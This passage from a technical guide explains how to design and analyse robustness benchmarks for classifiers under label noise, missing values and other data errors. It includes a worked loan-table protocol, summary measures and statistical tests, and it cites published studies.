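| Between categories that a classifier confuses | 70.75% | 72.02% |
| Real listing errors | 63.71% | 63.72% |

Plain training lost 11 points with real errors and 3 with symmetric errors. ELR recovered about 1.3 points when the artificial errors followed a pattern, but none when the errors were real. Testing more levels of symmetric noise would not have shown these differences.

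Part of the gap may come from how Rączkowska and colleagues built the dataset. They took the correctly labelled products from the most popular items, whose categories experts check. The training set with real errors therefore contains few obscure products with correct labels, but the model is tested on such products. In the artificial versions, most obscure products keep their correct labels.

*NoisywikiHow* (2023) reports the opposite for articles from the how-to website wikiHow, where models generalised much better with real errors than with artificial ones at the same level. Random noise can therefore understate or overstate the harm from real errors. On both datasets, however, many methods designed for noisy labels handled artificial errors better than real ones.

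These results are a reason to keep the schedule of levels and vary the error mechanism as well. Jiang and colleagues did this with photographs, using ten levels of symmetric noise and the same ten levels of real errors from web searches. For the real errors, they replaced a share of the images in each class with images that a search had wrongly returned for that class, and left the labels unchanged. This took about 800,000 human judgements on 212,588 images. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the web errors change the image as well as making its label wrong, and some of the new images show things that belong to none of the classes.

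Most testers can't do that, but they can run random errors at every level and one or two structured mechanisms at a few. At each level compared, the random and structured errors should actually produce the same number of wrong labels. In the earlier class-conditional example, the bank mislabelled 2% of repaid loans and 15% of defaults, or 5.9% of all loans. Multiplying both rates by 1.7 makes 10% of all labels wrong, which a tester can compare directly with 10% random flips.

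A single realistic corruption is the better test when you are testing for one known situation. If the bank is about to take over another lender's records and knows that 12% of the incomes are missing, mostly from one branch, it should reproduce that pattern. A naturally dirty dataset is better when the kind of error matters more than the amount, provided that verified labels exist for testing. Someone choosing a method to correct product categories would learn more from AlleNoise than from a grid of random label flips. But many such datasets have only one error rate, and Jiang and colleagues point out that it is often unknown.

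### Range, number and spacing of levels

Published schedules differ considerably:

| Source | Damage | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Brodley and Friedl | Labels swapped within confusable pairs | 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40% |
| Jackson and colleagues | Random label flips | 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Symmetric and web label errors | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80% |
| Budach and colleagues | Most error types | 0 to 100% in steps of 10 |

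The range of noise levels should start at zero, include the error rate expected in practice, and continue until the methods clearly fail or the data has no signal left. With two classes, random flips leave no information at 50%, so 40% is a sensible maximum. A run at 50% is still a useful check, because the AUC should be close to 0.5 when averaged over several draws. A clearly higher value suggests that the clean labels have leaked into training. With 100 classes, as in one of the image datasets that Jiang and colleagues used, some signal remains even at 80%.

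Structured errors can make labels uninformative at a lower overall error rate than random errors do. If the tester scales up the bank's pattern until 20% of all labels are wrong, 51% of defaults are recorded as repaid. At about 35%, the recorded labels give no information about the true ones. The structured schedule for the loan table should therefore stop at around 20%, although the random one continues to 40%.

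For label errors, it makes sense to test more levels at the low end, because the first few per cent of flipped labels remove the most information and many real error rates are low. Missing values may need more levels at the high end, since Budach and colleagues found only one sharp drop in performance with incomplete training data, and it came after half the values were missing.

The levels should also be spaced by how much they actually damage the data, not by the parameter setting. To study duplicates, Budach and colleagues enlarged the dataset by factors of 10/9, 10/8 and so on up to 5, which lowered uniqueness by 0.1 at each step. Equal steps in dataset size would have put most of the levels where uniqueness hardly changes.

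Five or six levels are usually enough for a first comparison. If two curves cross or one bends sharply between 20% and 40%, the tester can add a level at 30%. The tester should then run every method at the new level and state in the report that they added it after seeing the results.

### Combining error types

Real tables contain several kinds of error at once. Suppose the tester wants to study wrong labels, missing incomes and noisy loan amounts at six levels each, including zero. A full grid has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 conditions. Five methods and five draws bring the total to 5,400 training runs, before any tuning. Restat and colleagues had to restrict their design to get down to 60 conditions, even though they studied only missing values.

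Varying one error type at a time takes far fewer runs. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) tested TabPFN, another pretrained model for tables, this way. To measure the effect of wrong labels, it kept the data at 6,000 rows with 2 informative and 14 random features and varied only the share of wrong labels, from 0 to 35%. With this approach, the loan example needs only 16 conditions (one clean dataset and five damage levels for each error type) and 400 runs.

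Testing one error type at a time can't detect interactions. Wrong labels and missing incomes might each lower the score by two points alone but by seven together. Testing each pair of error types at a moderate level, and then all three together, adds only four conditions and 100 runs. If a pair does much more harm than the sum of the two separate effects, it is worth testing on a small grid of levels.

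A tester who has estimates of the bank's actual error rates can also scale all the error types together. If the estimates are 5% wrong labels and 10% missing incomes, the levels could be half, one, two and four times those rates. This shows how the methods perform as record-keeping gets worse, but not which type of error causes any drop in performance.

When a test combines several types of error, the tester should use the clean table to decide where each type occurs. Suppose the tester corrupts employment status and then deletes incomes more often for the self-employed. If the deletion step uses the corrupted column, it deletes incomes for some of the wrong applicants, and the link between true employment status and missing income weakens as more statuses are corrupted. The tester can avoid this by choosing all the cells to damage before changing any of them.

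### Nested perturbation

If the tester draws new rows at every level, the score may rise between 10% and 20% simply because the first 80 flips happened to do unusual harm. Nested perturbation avoids this by keeping all the earlier damage and adding to it:

```
once per draw:
    for each training sample i:
        u[i] = random number between 0 and 1
for each level:
    start again from the clean training data
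    for each training sample i:
        if u[i] < level:  damage sample i
```

For four of the applicants, the result might be:

| Applicant | Random number | Level 10% | Level 20% | Level 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | Flipped | Flipped | Flipped |
| B | 0.16 | Correct | Flipped | Flipped |
| C | 0.33 | Correct | Correct | Flipped |
| D | 0.81 | Correct | Correct | Correct |

To flip exactly 80 or 160 labels, the tester can sort the rows by their random numbers and take the first 80 or 160. For structured errors, the program compares each row's random number with that row's own error probability. Rows damaged at one level stay damaged at higher levels as long as no row's error probability falls when the level rises.

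A changed label should also keep its new value at higher noise levels, so a label that becomes "cat" at 10% should still be "cat" at 20%. For numeric noise, the tester draws one standard normal number per value and multiplies it by the noise level, so each error grows but keeps its sign.

Budach and colleagues fixed the random seed for categorical features so that the damage at 0.2 would be "a direct extension" of the damage at 0.1. A fixed seed doesn't guarantee this in every program, because some sampling functions pick different rows when the sample size increases. The tester should check that every row picked at one level is also picked at the next higher level.

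Nesting makes each curve smoother, but an unlucky choice of the first 40 rows affects the whole series. Because a smooth curve can still be imprecise, the tester needs to repeat the whole series with new random numbers.

### The same damaged copies for every method

Every method should train on the same damaged copies of the data. Otherwise, one method may get an easier set of flips than another, and part of the difference between them will be due to chance.

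The gain can be large. Suppose the scores of two methods each vary between draws with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that with shared copies the scores have a correlation of 0.8, because a harmful draw usually hurts both. The variance of the difference is then

1.5² + 1.5² − 2 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.9,

which gives a standard deviation of 0.95 points. With independent draws, the last term disappears and the standard deviation is √4.5 ≈ 2.12. Five shared draws therefore measure the difference as precisely as 25 independent ones. The tester can't know the correlation in advance but can calculate it from the results.

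*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) applies the same principle to artificial regression data. For each base dataset, it fixes the data's structure, generating functions and feature order, and varies only the noise condition. This makes a difference in results between two conditions easier to attribute to the noise.

The damage and the training should use separate random seeds. If they share one generator, damaging more rows may use up more random numbers, so a neural network trained at 20% damage would start from different weights than one trained at 10%. The measured difference would then partly reflect the starting weights. Budach and colleagues used five seeds for the damage and one constant seed for all the regression models that accept one. This separates the effect of the damage from that of the starting weights, but a neural network's results then depend on a single set of weights. Using a new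 training seed for each draw of the damage, and keeping it the same at all levels of that draw, avoids both problems.

### Errors that are already there

Splitting the data before adding errors, as Brodley and Friedl did, keeps the added errors out of the test set, but the training and test sets may still contain errors from the original data.

The earlier calculation with signal factors showed that 20% random flips on top of 5% existing errors make 23% of labels wrong. The total is below 25% because a flip that lands on a wrong label removes an error instead of adding one. In general, with existing errors *e* and injected flips *d*,

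total = *e* + *d* − 2*ed*.

| Injected flips | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels actually wrong | 5% | 9.5% | 14% | 23% | 32% | 41% |

The degradation curve therefore starts at 5%, and its first score already includes some harm. The formula assumes that the flips are random. If the existing errors are mostly defaults recorded as repaid, random flips can't show how much harm that pattern does.

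Deleting a random 20% of a column that already has 5% of its values missing leaves 24% empty. Budach and colleagues instead delete only enough values to bring the total to 20%. Some empty cells are not errors. In their house-price data, the year the garage was built is missing for houses without a garage. They gave these cells a different placeholder from the injected gaps, so that a model could still distinguish "no garage" from "year unknown".

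*TabICLv2* tried to limit errors already in the data by choosing six datasets on which the best method had a very high AUC. This is a sensible filter, because badly mislabelled data rarely produces such scores. But the filter also restricts the test to easy problems, where a method may tolerate more noise than it would elsewhere.

Errors in the test set need separate attention. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used datasets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five people reviewed each flagged label in a sample. The estimated error rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of sketches. The rate was about 6% for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A later expert review found problems in 16% of the ImageNet images that the algorithm had not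 flagged, which brings the total closer to 20%. In more than half of those extra cases, two labels were correct, so the number of plainly wrong labels is lower.

Correcting the label errors in ImageNet's test set barely changed the ranking of 34 models on the whole set, but almost reversed it on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the systematic errors that the training and test labels share. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9% of the test set.

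The reversal may be partly due to how the errors were found. ResNet-50 was used to flag suspicious ImageNet labels, so the corrected images are ones where its prediction differed from the original label. This probably helps ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and perhaps its smaller relative too. The advice to correct the test labels first still holds. The loan table has only 200 test labels to check, compared with 800 training labels, and checking them also gives an estimate of the error rate in the training labels. If 10 of the 200 are wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

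### Clean or damaged validation data

Most methods need validation data to choose their settings or decide when to stop training. The tester has to decide whether the validation labels should be clean or damaged, because the choice can change the scores. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) repeated its experiments with clean validation labels, and most methods did better, although its main findings still held.

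Damaged validation data is more realistic, since a bank with bad records has no clean set to tune on. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) objects for this reason to the common practice of tuning on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and argues that a noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models. With symmetric noise, it is reliable on average because the noise shrinks every difference in accuracy by the same factor.

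Human labeling errors can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compared two classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with noisy human labels. The first scored 46.5% on the noisy validation labels and the second 45.9%, but on the correct labels they scored 65.8% and 69.9%. Symmetric noise should preserve the ranking, since a rate of 31% would lower the first score from 65.8% to 46.5% and the second from 69.9% to about 49%. The better classifier probably lost its lead because its mistakes matched the human errors less often.

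The size of the validation set also matters. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) found that noisy validation images were as useful for correcting labels in CIFAR-10 as 1,500 to 3,000 additional clean ones, and more useful than the 1,000 that earlier methods typically used. The loan table has far fewer rows to spare. If the tester sets aside 160 of the 800 training rows for validation and 20% of their labels are flipped, those rows distinguish two models about as well as 58 cleanly labeled rows would. If 40% are flipped, they do so only about as well as 6 would. Tuning at that level is close to guesswork, and rechecking even 50 labels by hand would clearly improve it.

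Damaged validation data is the better default for comparing methods on records like the bank's. Clean validation data suits the narrower question of how well each method can learn from damaged data if someone else picks the right settings. Every method needs to be tuned on the same kind of validation data, and readers need to know which kind. In AlleNoise, for example, the validation labels contained errors, but Rączkowska and colleagues tuned the methods on the correctly labelled part of the set, which a user with unverified labels could not identify.

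The test set must not be used to choose when to stop training. Many studies of neural networks report the best test accuracy at any point in training, or the average over the last few passes through the data. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports both, along with the test accuracy at the point where accuracy on noisy validation labels was highest. Only this last measure uses a stopping point that a user without clean labels could have chosen.

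### Retuning or fixing the settings

Hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, can stay the same at every level or be retuned for each one. Fixed settings show what happens when errors enter the records and nobody adjusts the model, while retuning shows what a careful developer could achieve with the damaged data. Brodley and Friedl used one pruning setting for their decision trees at every noise level and left the link between pruning and noise for future work. Stronger pruning might have made the trees more robust.

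The choice of settings can change the conclusion of a comparison. When Jackson and colleagues went from no noise to 30% random flips, the accuracy of FT Transformer fell by 2.2% on average over all the settings they tried, but by only 0.8% with the best settings. CatBoost and the other boosted-tree models varied much less. A tester who tries one arbitrary setting for each method would therefore tend to favour boosted trees.

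*Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) criticises the usual practice of using the same, apparently arbitrary, learning rate for every method and keeping each method's own parameters fixed across noise levels. Loss functions differ in the size of their gradients, so a learning rate that suits one may work poorly for another. The paper instead gives every method the same search procedure and budget.

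With 20 candidate settings, retuning for every draw at every level multiplies the number of training runs by more than 20. A reasonable compromise is to retune once per level on a separate draw, then use the chosen settings for all the other draws at that level.

### A complete protocol for the loan table

The bank wants to compare logistic regression, boosted trees and a small neural network. It worries about wrong labels and missing incomes.

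1. Write down the methods, error types, levels, number of draws and main metric (here AUC) before training anything.
2. Split the 1,000 applicants into 800 for training and 200 for testing, keeping the class proportions equal. Recheck the 200 test labels against the repayment files, correct them, and use the number of corrections to estimate how many training labels are wrong.
3. Fix the conditions:

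| Damage to the 800 training rows | Levels | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| Random label flips | 5, 10, 20, 30, 40% | 5 |
| Label errors in the bank's own pattern | 5, 10, 20% of all labels | 3 |
| Incomes missing at random from the whole table | 20, 40, 60% | 3 |
| Incomes missing mostly for high earners | 20, 40, 60% | 3 |
| Bank-pattern label errors with high earners' incomes missing | 10% and 40% | 1 |

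4. For each of ten draws, give every training row one random number for label errors and another for missing incomes. Use them at every level, so that the damage is nested. Make an eleventh draw for tuning only.
5. Create the damaged copies from the clean table and save them with their masks. Count the realised damage, and check that each mask contains the one below it.
6. On the tuning draw, divide the 800 rows into 640 for training and 160 for validation, using the same division for all methods and levels. Both parts contain the damage. Try 20 settings per method in each condition and keep the one with the highest validation AUC, including the number of training rounds where that applies.
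7. For each of the other ten draws, train every method from scratch on all 800 damaged rows with the chosen settings. Fill missing incomes in the same way for all three methods, using only the damaged copy. Give each draw its own training seed and keep it at every level. In the undamaged condition, only the training seed changes.
8. Score each model on the same 200 test applicants.
9. Run random flips at 50% as a check, with the settings from the 40% level. If the average AUC is clearly above 0.5, look for a leak before trusting any other result.

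The main comparison takes 480 training runs (16 conditions × 3 methods × 10 draws). Tuning adds 960 and the check at 50% adds 30, for a total of 1,470. At two seconds per run, that takes about 50 minutes.

The design uses the same test set for every draw because the bank rechecked only those 200 labels. If the bank had rechecked all 1,000, a new split for each draw would be better, since the results would depend less on which applicants happened to be in the test set. Brodley and Friedl made a new split for each of their ten runs.

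The tester should save each test applicant's predicted default probability in every run, as well as the overall scores. The tester can then calculate another metric, or look at the self-employed separately, without retraining the models.

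## Reading and comparing the results

A finished schedule gives one degradation curve for each method, and the curves may cross, as those of CatBoost and FT Transformer did. Here are two invented methods, trained with random label flips, and their accuracy in per cent:

| | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 88 | 84 | 77 | 66 |
| Method B | 86 | 85 | 83 | 80 | 75 |

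A is better up to 20% noise and B is better from 30%. Straight lines between the points cross at 22.5%. A tester with dozens of such curves will want to summarize each as one number, but the choice of number can decide which method looks better.

### Summary measures

Let *S*₀ be the score on clean training data and *S*ₓ the score at noise level *x*, both in per cent. Three measures compare these two scores, and a lower value is better for all of them:

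absolute drop = *S*₀ − *S*ₓ

relative loss of accuracy = (*S*₀ − *S*ₓ) / *S*₀

equalised loss of accuracy = (100 − *S*ₓ) / *S*₀.

The relative and equalised losses come from José Sáez and colleagues. Two further measures use the whole curve: its average height, which is the area under it divided by its width, and the noise level at which the score falls to a chosen limit. For methods A and B they give:

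| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop at 20% | 6 | 3 | B |
| Relative loss at 20% | 0.067 | 0.035 | B |
| Equalised loss at 20% | 0.178 | 0.198 | A |
| Equalised loss at 40% | 0.378 | 0.291 | B |
| Average height, 0 to 20% | 87.5 | 84.8 | A |
| Average height, 0 to 40% | 81.8 | 82.1 | B |
| Noise level at which accuracy reaches 84% | 20% | 15% | A |
| Noise level at which accuracy reaches 80% | 26% | 30% | B |

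The absolute drop and the relative loss don't account for how good the method was to begin with. At 20% noise, A still scores a point more than B, yet its drop is twice as large. The problem is worse when the starting scores are far apart. Suppose one method falls from 95 to 85 and another from 70 to 68. The relative loss is 0.105 for the first and 0.029 for the second, so the second looks more robust even though it scores 17 points less on the damaged data. The equalised loss reverses the order, at 0.158 for the first and 0.457 for the second.

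The equalised loss has the opposite weakness. It equals the relative loss plus (100 − *S*₀)/*S*₀, a term that is present before the tester adds any noise. For the method that starts at 70, this term accounts for 0.429 of the equalised loss of 0.457. The equalised loss therefore largely measures overall accuracy, and a tester who reports it should also give the relative loss.

Neither measure allows for the majority-class baseline, which is 70% on the loan table, so the method that starts at 70 had no advantage there to lose. A tester can calculate the share of the advantage that survives:

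advantage kept = (*S*ₓ − baseline) / (*S*₀ − baseline).

The method that falls from 95 to 85 keeps 60% of its advantage over the baseline on the loan table. On a dataset with two equally common classes, where the baseline is 50%, it would keep 78%. The formula becomes unstable when the clean score is close to the baseline.

To find the average height, the tester joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the range. This area is unrelated to AUC. With evenly spaced levels, the two end points get half the weight of the others, so method A's average over the full range is (45 + 88 + 84 + 77 + 33)/4 ≈ 81.8. With unevenly spaced levels, a plain average of the scores would give too much weight to the part of the range where the levels are close together.

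Whether A or B has the higher average accuracy depends on the range of error rates, and any choice of range involves an assumption about which rates are likely. An average over 0 to 40% gives an error rate of 35% the same weight as one of 5%. If the bank has some idea of its error rate, it can weight the scores by how likely each level is. With weights of 10, 50, 30 and 10% on the first four levels, A has an expected accuracy of 85.9% and B has 84.0%.

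The crossing level suits a user who needs a minimum score, such as one set by a contract, but it is imprecise where the curve is flat. Between 10 and 20% noise, B loses 0.2 points for each percentage point of noise, so an error of one point in its score moves the crossing by five percentage points. If a curve never reaches the limit, the tester should report "above 40%" instead of extending the curve.

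### Fitting a sigmoid curve

The Sigmoid Rule Framework summarises a whole curve with a few parameters. Mirylenka, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *On classifier behavior in the presence of mislabeling noise*, plot accuracy against a logarithmic signal-to-noise ratio

*Z* = ln(1 + correct labels) − ln(1 + wrong labels)

and fit an S-shaped curve:

*f*(*Z*) = *m* + (*M* − *m*) / (1 + *b*·e^(−*c*(*Z* − *d*))).

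For the 800 training loans, *Z* is 6.69 with no wrong labels, 2.19 at 10% noise, 1.38 at 20%, 0.40 at 40% and 0 at 50%. The value for clean data depends on the size of the dataset. With 8,000 rows it would be 8.99, while the values for noisy data would hardly change.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *M* and *m* | Highest and lowest accuracy |
| *r* = *M* − *m* | Span of the accuracy |
| *c* | Steepness of the curve |
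| *d* + ln(*b*)/*c* | Midpoint, where accuracy is halfway between *m* and *M* |
| Active range | Values of *Z* over which accuracy rises from 5% to 95% of its span |
| *w* | Width of the active range |
| *r*/*w* | Accuracy gained per unit of *Z* within the active range |

Some of these quantities are redundant. The parameters *b* and *d* only move the curve sideways, so four numbers describe it completely, and the width of the active range always equals 5.89/*c*.

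A curve with *M* = 90, *m* = 10, *c* = 2 and a midpoint of zero fits Method A's scores to within 1.3 points. It predicts 90.0, 89.0, 85.3, 77.5 and 65.4. The active range ends at *Z* = 1.47, which corresponds to about 19% noise. Below that level, cleaning the labels further would improve the scores only slightly.

But a curve with *m* = 40, *c* = 1.96 and a midpoint of 0.36 fits the same five scores slightly better. The schedule stops at 40% noise, so it provides almost no information about the lower half of the curve. Mirylenka and colleagues avoided this problem by using 20 levels from 0 to 95%. They justify the highest levels by noting that old labels can go out of date, for example when a user's preferences change. For ordinary labelling errors, accuracy at 95% noise is of little interest.

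Mirylenka and colleagues applied the framework to five classifiers on 24 datasets, 14 real and 10 artificial. On average, a support vector machine gained accuracy fastest as the labels became cleaner, and so lost it fastest as they became noisier. On wine data, it improved twice as fast as a nearest-neighbour classifier. They generally favour a steep curve with a large span, but recommend the lowest *r*/*w* to anyone who needs stable accuracy when noise levels vary.

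The reported correlations between measured and fitted accuracy are weaker evidence for the fit than they look. For sequence classifiers using data from a wall-following robot, the correlation was above 0.99 for hidden Markov models, and 0.9947 and 0.9962 for two versions of a recurrent neural network. The *p*-values for the two networks, 0.0053 and 0.0038, are exactly 1 minus the correlation, which happens when a correlation test uses four points. A curve with four free parameters can pass very close to four rising points. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so it would still be perfect if every prediction were ten points too high. A tester who uses the framework should report the average error in accuracy points, preferably at levels left out of the fit.

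### Paired tests across datasets

Repeating a random perturbation on one dataset shows how reliably one method beats another on that dataset. A claim about the methods in general needs several datasets, with each dataset counted as one result. Fifteen datasets with five random perturbations each provide 15 independent results, not 75, so the tester should average the five scores within each dataset before running a statistical test.

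Datasets differ greatly in difficulty, so the test should compare scores within each one. These invented results show the accuracy of one method:

| Dataset | Clean labels | 40% noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 93 | 3 |
| 2 | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| 4 | 76 | 73 | 3 |
| 5 | 69 | 66 | 3 |
| Average | 83 | 80 | 3 |

A paired *t*-test uses only the last column. The losses have a standard deviation of 0.71, so their average has a standard error of 0.71/√5 = 0.32. The average loss is more than nine standard errors from zero (*p* = 0.0007), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 3.9 points.

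An unpaired test treats the two columns of scores as unrelated groups. Each group has a standard deviation of about 11 points because the datasets differ so much. The average loss is still three points, but its standard error is now 6.9. The *p*-value is 0.67, so the test does not detect the effect of the noise, even though the noise reduced accuracy on every dataset.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a safer choice when a few datasets have extreme losses. It ranks the losses by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. It needs at least six datasets to reach significance at the 0.05 level, because with five its two-sided *p*-value cannot fall below 0.0625 even if every dataset shows a loss.

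To compare two methods' scores at a given level, the tester can calculate the difference between them on each dataset and test those differences in the same way. To see whether one method *loses less*, the tester compares the two losses on each dataset instead. At 20% noise, for example, B loses less than A but still scores lower. A is not shown to be less robust than B just because A's loss is significant and B's is not. If A loses 3.0 points and B loses 2.5, a little more variation in B's results is enough to make only A's loss significant.

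### The ANOVA in *Fault Lines*

Jackson and colleagues found "no significant degradation" in accuracy up to 40% random label noise for their strongest models, including CatBoost, Robust-GBDT and FT Transformer. They compared accuracy across noise levels with a one-way ANOVA (analysis of variance), which checks whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the variation within the groups would explain. The *p*-value was 0.670. Accuracy fell significantly once noise reached 50%.

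A one-way ANOVA does not pair the scores from each dataset, so it has the same weakness as the unpaired test above. The 15 datasets are very different. Judging by their class ratios, a model that always predicts the more common class would score about 58% on the hospital readmission data and 99% on the sepsis data. A consistent loss of one or two points would be hard to see against that variation between datasets.

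The follow-up comparisons between pairs of noise levels suggest that the analysis was insensitive. Jackson and colleagues report a mean difference of about −0.059 with an adjusted *p*-value above 0.698. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the test could not distinguish a loss of nearly six points from chance. The three models' average accuracy fell by much less, between 1.0 and 1.5 points, when 30 to 40% of labels were wrong. The ANOVA also covered only accuracy, so it did not test the fall of about five points in CatBoost's average AUC.

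The models may still be robust in practice, since a loss of one point is small. But a non-significant result does not show that a loss is zero or negligible. An equivalence test can show that it is negligible:

1. Before looking at the results, choose the largest loss that would not matter, for example two accuracy points.
2. For each dataset, subtract the average accuracy at 40% noise from the average accuracy on clean labels.
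3. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the mean of these losses. (Checking it against both limits corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)
4. If the whole interval lies between −2 and 2, conclude that the average loss is negligible. If it lies entirely above 2, conclude that the loss matters. Otherwise the data cannot settle the question.

For the five invented datasets, the interval runs from 2.3 to 3.7 points, so the loss exceeds the two-point limit. With a limit of five points, the same loss would count as negligible, so the tester has to choose the limit in advance and explain the choice. Jackson and colleagues could run this test separately for each model using scores they already have. They should also report the largest loss on any one dataset, because the average loss can be small even when the loss on one dataset is serious.

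### Reporting uncertainty

The bank has one table, so it cannot test across datasets. It can still compute a confidence interval for the difference between two methods on that table. If the difference varies between shared draws with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, as in the earlier example, ten draws give a 95% interval of about ±0.7 points.

This interval covers the randomness in the damage and training but not the choice of test applicants. Suppose that only A is right for 13 of the 200 test applicants and only B is right for 7. A leads by three points, but the standard error from the test sample alone is 2.2 points. More draws of the damage cannot reduce this error, because every draw uses the same 200 applicants.

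The tester can estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap, using the saved predictions. In each round, the tester picks 200 test applicants at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the methods. The middle 95% of the results from 1,000 rounds form the interval. If the tester also picks the draws of the damage at random in each round, the interval includes both sources of uncertainty.

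The saved predictions also show whether two methods fail on the same people. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* examines both the individual performance of classifiers and this agreement between them, which it calls congruence. Two models with 75% accuracy may share nearly all their mistakes or hardly any, and combining them is likely to help only if their mistakes differ.

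A chart can show each draw as a thin line behind the average curve. These lines are more informative than error bars when the damage is nested, because they show which scores come from the same draw. If the chart has error bars, the caption needs to identify them as standard deviations, standard errors or confidence intervals. With ten draws, a standard deviation is more than three times as large as a standard error.

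The bank's protocol compares three pairs of methods in 16 conditions, which makes 48 comparisons. If there were no real differences, about two of these would be significant at the 5% level on average. The main conclusion should therefore be based on one comparison chosen in advance, such as the average height of the curve from 0 to 20% random flips. The tester can treat the rest as exploratory or correct their *p*-values for the number of tests.

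### What the main comparisons found

Nettleton and co-workers published an early systematic comparison in 2010. According to Mirylenka and colleagues, Nettleton's team added noise to the features and class labels of 13 datasets and tested four classifiers: naive Bayes, a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a support vector machine. Naive Bayes was the least affected by the noise.

Budach and colleagues covered more ground, with five algorithms each for classification, regression and clustering, and three datasets for each task. The classification results for the three placements of the damage were:

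| Damage | Training set only | Test set only | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent spellings | Little effect | Slow, slight decline | Less harm than in the test set alone |
| Missing values | Mostly small decline | Falls below the majority-class baseline | Less harm than in the test set alone |
| Feature errors | Small effect at first, then often a steep fall | Steady decline, mostly above the baseline | Similar to training only, but better for linear models |
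| Wrong labels | At 20%, most methods lose no more than 10% of F1 | At 20%, F1 appears up to about 10% too low | Similar to training only, until scores rise again |
| Duplicates | Little effect, except on German Credit | Little effect | Little effect, except on German Credit |

The rise in the last column for wrong labels comes from the flipped labels, not from a recovery. With two classes, a model trained on mostly flipped labels learns to predict the opposite class. If most of the test labels are also flipped, those predictions count as correct.

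Budach and colleagues conclude that a classifier can train on data with 80% correct labels "without significant loss", but they did not run a significance test, and a loss of 10% may be important. For example, if F1 falls by 10%, from 0.70 to 0.63, and random guessing scores 0.50, the model loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. Their overview also rates the effect of missing values on classification with a single "high", although the effect differs between the three placements.

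Regression performance was measured by *R*², the share of the variation in the target that the model explains. Missing values, feature errors and wrong targets all reduced it seriously. Random forests were the most robust method overall, but not when the targets were wrong. On a dataset of used cars, noisy training targets greatly reduced the scores of random forests and decision trees, while the score of linear regression stayed almost constant.

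Clustering methods group similar samples without using labels, so wrong labels cannot affect the groups they find. Their scores still fell because Budach and colleagues compared the groups with the damaged labels. The test setup also explains why one clustering method almost regained its score on clean data at the maximum level of feature errors, on forest data with mostly yes-or-no features. At that level, every yes had become a no and every no a yes, which left the information in those features intact.

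All these results come from models with mostly default settings. The results for the support vector machine and the multilayer perceptron varied a lot between runs with wrong labels, so small differences between their curves mean little. *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, extends it to 19 algorithms with the same three placements.

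Several of these studies suggest that support vector machines are comparatively sensitive to wrong labels. In the experiments by Jackson and colleagues, the average accuracy of a support vector machine fell from 83.4% on clean labels to 78.1% with 30 to 40% of labels flipped at random. Robust-GBDT scored 84.3% at those noise levels, better than the support vector machine on clean data. One exception is the telephone-customer data, where the support vector machine's performance fell steeply only when about half of the training labels were wrong.

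### Robustness depends on the dataset too

Budach and colleagues found that noisy training features made linear regression's performance collapse suddenly on a table of 1,460 houses with 79 features. Ridge regression, an almost identical method that penalises large coefficients, did not collapse. Duplicates harmed decision trees and the multilayer perceptron on the 1,000 rows of German Credit, but had little effect on the larger classification datasets. A statement such as "linear regression tolerates noisy features" should therefore include the kind of dataset.

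Jackson and colleagues looked for such patterns by correlating dataset characteristics with the change in performance between 0 and 30% random flips. A negative coefficient means that datasets with more of the characteristic suffered larger losses. Each cell gives the coefficients for accuracy and AUC, and an asterisk marks *p* < 0.05:

| Model | Number of columns | Features per row of data | Class balance |
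|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | −0.03 / −0.62* | −0.01 / −0.66* | −0.44 / 0.45 |
| CatBoost | −0.75* / −0.50 | −0.68* / −0.52* | −0.41 / 0.37 |
| Support vector machine | −0.54* / −0.49 | −0.57* / −0.52* | 0.28 / 0.34 |
| FT Transformer | −0.73* / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.05 | −0.45 / 0.22 |

Models were generally more vulnerable on tables with more columns, but this depended on the metric. ResNet lost more AUC but not more accuracy on wider tables, while FT Transformer lost more accuracy but not more AUC. On more balanced datasets, models tended to lose more accuracy and less AUC, except for the support vector machine, which lost less of both. None of the correlations with class balance was significant. The pattern for accuracy may be partly because a model that mostly predicts the common class on very unbalanced data has little accuracy to lose.

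With 15 datasets, the coefficients are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for CatBoost's −0.75 runs from about −0.91 to −0.38. The two very wide datasets missing from FT Transformer's results may account for much of CatBoost's coefficient, but they cannot explain FT Transformer's −0.73, which comes from the other 13 datasets. Recalculating the correlations with ranks would show how much the coefficients depend on the widest datasets.

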